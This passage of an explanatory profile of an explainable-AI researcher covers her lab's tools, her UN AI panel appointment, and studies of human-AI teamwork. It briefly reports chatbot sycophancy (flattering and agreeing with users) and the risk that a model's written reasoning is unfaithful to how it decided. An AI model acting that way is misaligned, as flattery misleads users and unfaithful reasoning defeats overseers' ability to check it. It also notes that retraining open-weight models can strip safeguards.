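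As in RELIC, a language model (here GPT-4) splits the text into individual claims. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines with keywords connect similar claims in the two answers. The original texts stay available, and the user can collapse the claims.

In the main experiment, 160 people recruited online each judged five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. The pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset that records which answer people found more helpful, and a choice counted as accurate if it matched that record. Accuracy was 61.6 per cent with the ordinary display and 66.3 per cent with DxHF, a statistically significant difference. Among participants who had not rated their certainty at the maximum, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Judgements took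 an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

Guessing alone would give 50 per cent, so the gain of 4.7 points increased participants' advantage over chance by about 40 per cent, from 11.6 to 16.3 points.

Instead of spending the extra 18 seconds on DxHF, researchers could ask more people to judge each pair. If three people judged each pair in the ordinary display and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 67 per cent of the time, roughly as often as one person with DxHF. The two extra judgements would take at least 20 seconds, since the study excluded anyone who took less than 10 seconds per judgement, and probably much longer. Voting is also less effective in practice, because people tend to make the same mistakes on difficult pairs. On these figures, DxHF reaches that accuracy in less time.

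A smaller study with 36 people tested the parts of the design. Accuracy was 66.7 per cent with the full interface, 65.7 without the links and 63.0 without the shading. Participants also rated the full version most useful.

The experiment has a proper baseline, which the evaluations of RELIC and generAItor lacked, but it used only ten pairs of answers. The team had removed pairs that required specialist knowledge and pairs of very different length. "Accuracy" means agreement with earlier annotators, and some of the disagreement may be a legitimate difference of taste. Shi and colleagues did not train a reward model on the new judgements, so it is unclear how much they would improve a chatbot.

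They say that a list of claims is a bad basis for judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that readers might never take in the text as a whole. The language model that selects the relevant claims could also introduce its own bias.

### PleaSQLarify: asking the most useful question

People often give computers ambiguous instructions without noticing. "Show all the action movies and romantic comedies lasting 2 hours" could apply the time limit to both genres or only to the comedies. Most systems that translate such requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, return a result for the most probable reading. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) instead helps the user choose between the readings. The paper won a best paper award at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

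Their approach comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Speakers tend to start with a vague phrase and add detail only when the listener needs it. PleaSQLarify imitates this in five steps:

1. A language model translates the request into SQL up to 50 times, which produces a range of readings.
2. The program runs every query and groups those that return similar results. Two queries with different wording but the same result do not need a question to separate them.
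3. It looks for the pieces of SQL that are typical of each group.
4. It shows the user the piece that would reduce the uncertainty most, with an example query, and the user accepts or rejects it.
5. It removes the queries that do not fit the answer, groups the rest again and returns to step 3.

Step 4 uses expected information gain, which is the uncertainty before a question minus the average uncertainty after it. Uncertainty is measured as the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible readings. One participant noticed that "lasting 2 hours" could also mean "at least two hours", so the film request has four readings. If they are equally likely, H is 2 bits. Asking whether the limit applies to both genres leaves two readings, which reduces H to 1 bit, a gain of 1 bit. Asking about one specific reading would confirm it a quarter of the time and otherwise leave three readings. On average,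 1.19 bits would remain, a gain of 0.81 bits. The program would therefore ask about the genres first.

Chan and colleagues tested this on AMBROSIA, a collection of deliberately ambiguous database requests, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. Their method needed fewer questions than choosing questions at random or using the same calculation without grouping by results. It often needed three to five questions before all remaining queries did the same thing.

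Twelve computer scientists with some knowledge of SQL then tried the interface, which also shows a map of all the candidate queries. They completed 84.4 per cent of the subtasks, counting partial solutions. Four said they had not noticed an ambiguity until they saw the alternatives, and five found a query they liked better than the one they had planned. This is grounding in El-Assady's sense, because the participants had to decide what they meant.

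In at least one task, seven of the twelve participants could not find the reading they had started with, although they settled on another that satisfied them. One kept looking for a query that showed every column, which the model had rarely generated. The yes-or-no questions cannot lead to a reading that is missing from the first 50 queries. Another participant felt they were "validating more, rather than being in control".

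Participants rated the tool well compared with ordinary use of a language model, giving it 5.9 out of 7 for recognising different interpretations. But they made that comparison from memory, as nobody did the tasks without the tool. The questions also consist of pieces of SQL, so people who cannot read it, and who arguably need such help most, would need a plain-language version.

### Guidance: when to intervene

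Unlike PleaSQLarify, which responds to requests, some systems offer suggestions unasked. In visual analytics, guidance means the suggestions a system makes during an analysis. Sperrle and El-Assady had worked on guidance since their earlier research on topic models. In a 2021 system, software agents proposed changes to a topic model and, from the user's reactions, learned to make suggestions only when they were useful.

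*A Heuristic Approach for Dual Expert/End-User Evaluation of Guidance in Visual Analytics* (2023) notes that the field has no single method for evaluating guidance. Some researchers measure only whether people perform better with it, while others ask how users experience it. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2024) used human helpers in *A Wizard of Oz Study of Guidance Strategies and Dynamics*, where "Wizard of Oz" means that a person plays the part of the software. The team could observe which strategies people use to guide someone else before anyone builds those strategies into a program. They also varied the quality of the guidance to study the effect of bad advice. Earlier studies had shown that guidance can help, but had paid less attention to its timing and to the damage that misleading suggestions can do.

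### Agents that use the tools themselves

Guidance is one form of mixed-initiative system, in which either the person or the machine can take the next step or make a suggestion. In *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*, Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 90 such systems and classified their 207 agents, both people and software. They described each agent by how it is configured, what it knows about its surroundings, what it observes, how it communicates and what it can do. The design space also covers the infrastructure that connects the agents. The software agents had little autonomy and only occasionally adapted to what happened, so co-adaptation was still mostly one-sided, with people doing most of the adapting.

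More capable agents face a different obstacle, because visual analytics interfaces were designed for people. An agent that works from screenshots has to guess exact positions in a crowded chart, and one that reads the web page's code may find thousands of unlabelled shapes. Stähle, Gyarmati and colleagues, including Dominik Moritz of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed an alternative, the Visual Analytics Context Protocol, in *VACP* (2026). An application that uses the protocol gives the agent a structured description of its current state and a list of possible actions, such as selecting or filtering data. The agent can carry out these actions directly, without imitating a mouse. Developers can add the protocol to existing applications.

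In the team's tests, agents with VACP completed more tasks, took less time and processed less text than agents that relied on screenshots or page code. The team knew of no established benchmark for interactive visual analytics, so the result depends on the tasks they chose. Newer models may be better at reading screens, which would reduce the advantage.

Researchers studying how people and AI agents work in a shared interface need to see who did what and why. The lab has released MIVAIS, an open-source platform for such studies (Stähle, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). A central component controls what each agent may see, change and say to the others. The platform records their actions and messages alongside the screen, the participant's spoken comments and, if required, data such as heart rate. It also supports Wizard of Oz studies. The team rebuilt three existing systems on the platform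 and carried out case studies with three researchers. This work shows that specialists can use MIVAIS for different designs, but it involved too few people to measure how much work the platform saves them.

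## The United Nations panel and her public views on AI, 2026

On 12 February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed El-Assady to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the first global scientific body on the subject. Its 40 members serve until 11 February 2029. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish an assessment every year. They cannot set rules or enforce standards, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI. They present their findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states that the Assembly created in the same resolution as the panel in August 2025.

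### Selection and independence

An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the criteria were expertise in AI, a mix of disciplines, and a balance between regions, women and men, and developing and developed countries. Governments could also nominate candidates. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the applicants. He then recommended 40 people to the Assembly.

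The United States insisted on a recorded vote, and the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member's links with a state-owned bank.

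Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, doubts that this will keep the panel independent of industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. He also compares the panel with the UN's climate panel, which spends six or seven years on each assessment and has governments review the drafts. The AI panel wrote its first report in about three months. AI changes too fast for a seven-year cycle, but three months leave little time for outside experts to find mistakes.

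The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists El-Assady under Egypt as an ordinary member. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. At least two other members work close to El-Assady's field. Juho Kim works on interaction between people and AI, and Alvitta Ottley works on data visualisation.

### The first report

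The panel released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. No member has to endorse every point in it, so the text is not evidence of what El-Assady thinks, though some of it concerns the problems she works on.

One of these is how to look inside a model for dangerous behaviour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the panel considers this a promising source of information, provided the reasoning is faithful and legible. A model could produce a readable argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Another method is to train a small classifier on the numbers inside the model to predict, for instance, whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a classifier only if the company gives them access to those numbers.

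The same restriction affects the tools from El-Assady's lab. LayerFlow needs a model's embeddings, and generAItor needs its word probabilities. RELIC needs only the model's answers, so it is the easiest of the three to use on a commercial chatbot, but it reveals the least about what happens inside the model.

The panel also explains why language models produce fluent text more easily than true text. If the name in a true sentence about one person is replaced with someone else's, the sentence is still grammatical but may well be false. Readers who take fluency as a sign of reliability will not notice the error. The rationalization trap is a related mistake, in which people assume the model had human reasons for its output.

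### Salvaggio's objection

Two weeks after the release, Salvaggio (2026), a researcher on AI and the humanities at Cambridge, attacked the report's definition of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The article traces how mentions of people have gradually disappeared from official definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, referred to systems with "human-defined objectives" in 2019 but dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 still described a system as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The panel's definition begins with "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

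Salvaggio calls this "the system from nowhere". He fears that governments without their own AI researchers will adopt the definition and then find it harder to hold anyone responsible. His best example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed" this tendency. Salvaggio replies that training on human feedback strengthened it and that executives released the resulting chatbots.

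The way reward models learn supports his view. If people prefer flattering answers, training produces a flattering chatbot. The company chose what to ask those people, how to use their responses and when to release the product.

The report contains a partial answer to Salvaggio. The panel calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and notes that private firms make many decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio quotes a passage identifying design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, but argues that the rest of the report undermines it. His criticism is right about the definition and some of the wording, but too broad for the report as a whole.

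He also overstates his case when he writes that developers prompted models with language that allowed lying, so the models did not learn to lie. Training can produce behaviour that nobody intended, and a company is still responsible for releasing it. The panel could make both points in its next annual report, which is due in May 2027 according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

### Explanations for a person and a moment

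El-Assady gave her own views on AI in two interviews in 2026. Lennon and Mohamed (2026) spoke to her for UN News in April (*Putting humans at the centre*), and iMEdD, a Greek journalism organisation, interviewed her later in the year. She did not discuss catastrophic risk, loss of control over AI or a pause in its development in either.

In iMEdD's *Opening the "black box" with explainable AI*, El-Assady says an explanation must be both faithful to the model and comprehensible. She argues that machine learning researchers tend to produce faithful explanations that other people struggle to follow, while researchers who start from the user tend to produce clear and plausible explanations but often cannot guarantee that they are true of the model. She wants to combine the two approaches.

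An explanation should also come at the right time, with the right content and in the right form. Someone repairing a model may need to see how it works, but a journalist drafting a biography may only need a warning that the model could have invented a date. This idea goes further than her dissertation, which matched explanations to types of user, because the same user may need different explanations at different times.

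Her example for journalists is RELIC, which gives this kind of warning. RELIC is easy to understand and accurately shows how far a model's answers agree, but it does not explain why the model produced them. It nearly meets both conditions because it shows only agreement, and narrowing the question like this may be the most practical way to meet them with today's models.

### What to delegate, and what happens when managers forbid it

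El-Assady gladly gives AI structured, unambiguous tasks with fairly standard inputs and outputs, where mistakes have minor consequences. She thinks people should keep tasks that are ambiguous, have several good solutions or depend on their morality, style and judgement, where mistakes are more serious. She advises students to draft routine emails with AI but to step away from the computer when they need to think deeply. She argues that someone who delegates every decision and their whole style of writing is no longer the true author.

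Her rule depends on how structured a task is and how serious a mistake would be, and these two tests can conflict. For example, reading a breast cancer scan has a standard input and output, but a mistake can be fatal, so the rule does not settle who should do it.

She strongly advises newsrooms against banning AI tools, because staff will use them anyway without permission or supervision, which she calls "shadow AI". She says managers should instead train journalists to judge when a tool is suitable, and involve them in building specialised ones.

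The United Nations report cites a survey of European secondary schools in which only 38 per cent of schools had set rules for AI and 16 per cent had banned it, while 31 per cent of students used it to generate complete solutions. These figures show that students have taken up AI faster than schools have set rules for it. Testing her claim would require knowing whether students at schools with a ban used AI less, which the figures do not show.

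### Public computing and more languages

In the April interview, El-Assady called for a "public digital infrastructure" that would give everyone who wants to develop AI the resources to do so. She also wants models to include more languages and cultures, so that a few countries do not set the limits.

According to the panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them, though over 1,000 already have the digital and social foundations for proper inclusion. Poor coverage can be dangerous. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

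El-Assady did not say who would pay for public infrastructure. The panel believes that the investment need not be entirely public, and that developing the most advanced AI may require coalitions of countries. Most developers could more realistically use public computers to adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. That would help with local languages, but retraining can also remove a model's safeguards.

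### Watermarks

In April she also suggested watermarking to show whether a person or an AI had produced something. When iMEdD asked how realistic this was for journalism, she was more cautious. Some of her colleagues calculate the probability that a particular model wrote a given text. She said such a checker would label the US Constitution "100% AI-generated", because models have memorised it. She still thought verifying authorship was increasingly vital, but added that watermarking was "not my primary expertise".

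Her caveat is about detectors that examine a finished text, whereas a true watermark is added while the model is writing. In one common scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours words from one half. In 200 words, a human writer would pick from the favoured half about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7. A text with 140 such words is more than five standard deviations above that average, which would almost never happen by chance.

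The Constitution contains no such pattern, so a watermark detector would not make the mistake she describes. But the developer must agree to add a watermark, and a thorough paraphrase can remove it. A missing watermark therefore does not prove that a person wrote the text, and watermarking alone cannot do what she hoped for in April.

### Do people and AI do better together?

El-Assady's earlier statement that humans and computers perform better together than on their own could mean that the combination outperforms the person alone, or that it outperforms both the person and the machine. In its introduction to the interview, iMEdD presents the second, more demanding version as the goal of her work.

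Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested both versions in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a fraction of the standard deviation. If the better partner averages 80 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of −0.23 means the combination averages about 77.7.

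| Combination compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

The weaker version of her claim is well supported, but the stronger one fails on average. In nearly all the experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. People who are better than the AI at the task can often tell when to ignore it, while those who are worse will overrule some good advice and accept some bad advice.

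In another result directly relevant to El-Assady's field, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its advice. This result is an average across many kinds of explanation, so explanations suited to the person and the moment might still help, but researchers would have to show that they do.

These experiments are old by the standards of AI. According to the panel, the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent in 2026. AI now outperforms humans on more tasks, and combinations of humans and AI did worst in the experiments when the AI was the stronger of the two.

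In a newer trial, Gommers and colleagues (2026) studied breast cancer screening of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The combination did better than radiologists alone, but the trial did not test AI alone, so it does not establish whether the combination also does better than AI alone.

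El-Assady's rule for dividing tasks avoids part of the problem, because nobody can overrule the AI's correct answers when it does a routine task by itself. The panel similarly warns that adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve results. It would assign people to tasks that involve uncertainty, context or ethical judgement, or that no program can yet check. But only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis had divided subtasks between people and AI in advance, far too few to show that this works.

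Her rule also leaves out which partner is better at the task, a factor that mattered so much in the meta-analysis. AI may make some of the judgements she would reserve for people more accurately than they do. Accuracy matters a great deal for a medical diagnosis, but her argument does not depend on it for a moral decision or a personal essay, where the point is that the person remains responsible for the decision or is the author of the text.

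El-Assady's rule is harder to apply to learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice problems than those without AI, and students with a version that gave guided hints did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed, and the version with hints reduced this harm. The result supports El-Assady's advice to formulate one's own thoughts first. Yet practice problems are structured and unambiguous, and mistakes on them have few consequences, so by her rule a student could hand them to the AI and miss the learning they are meant to provide.
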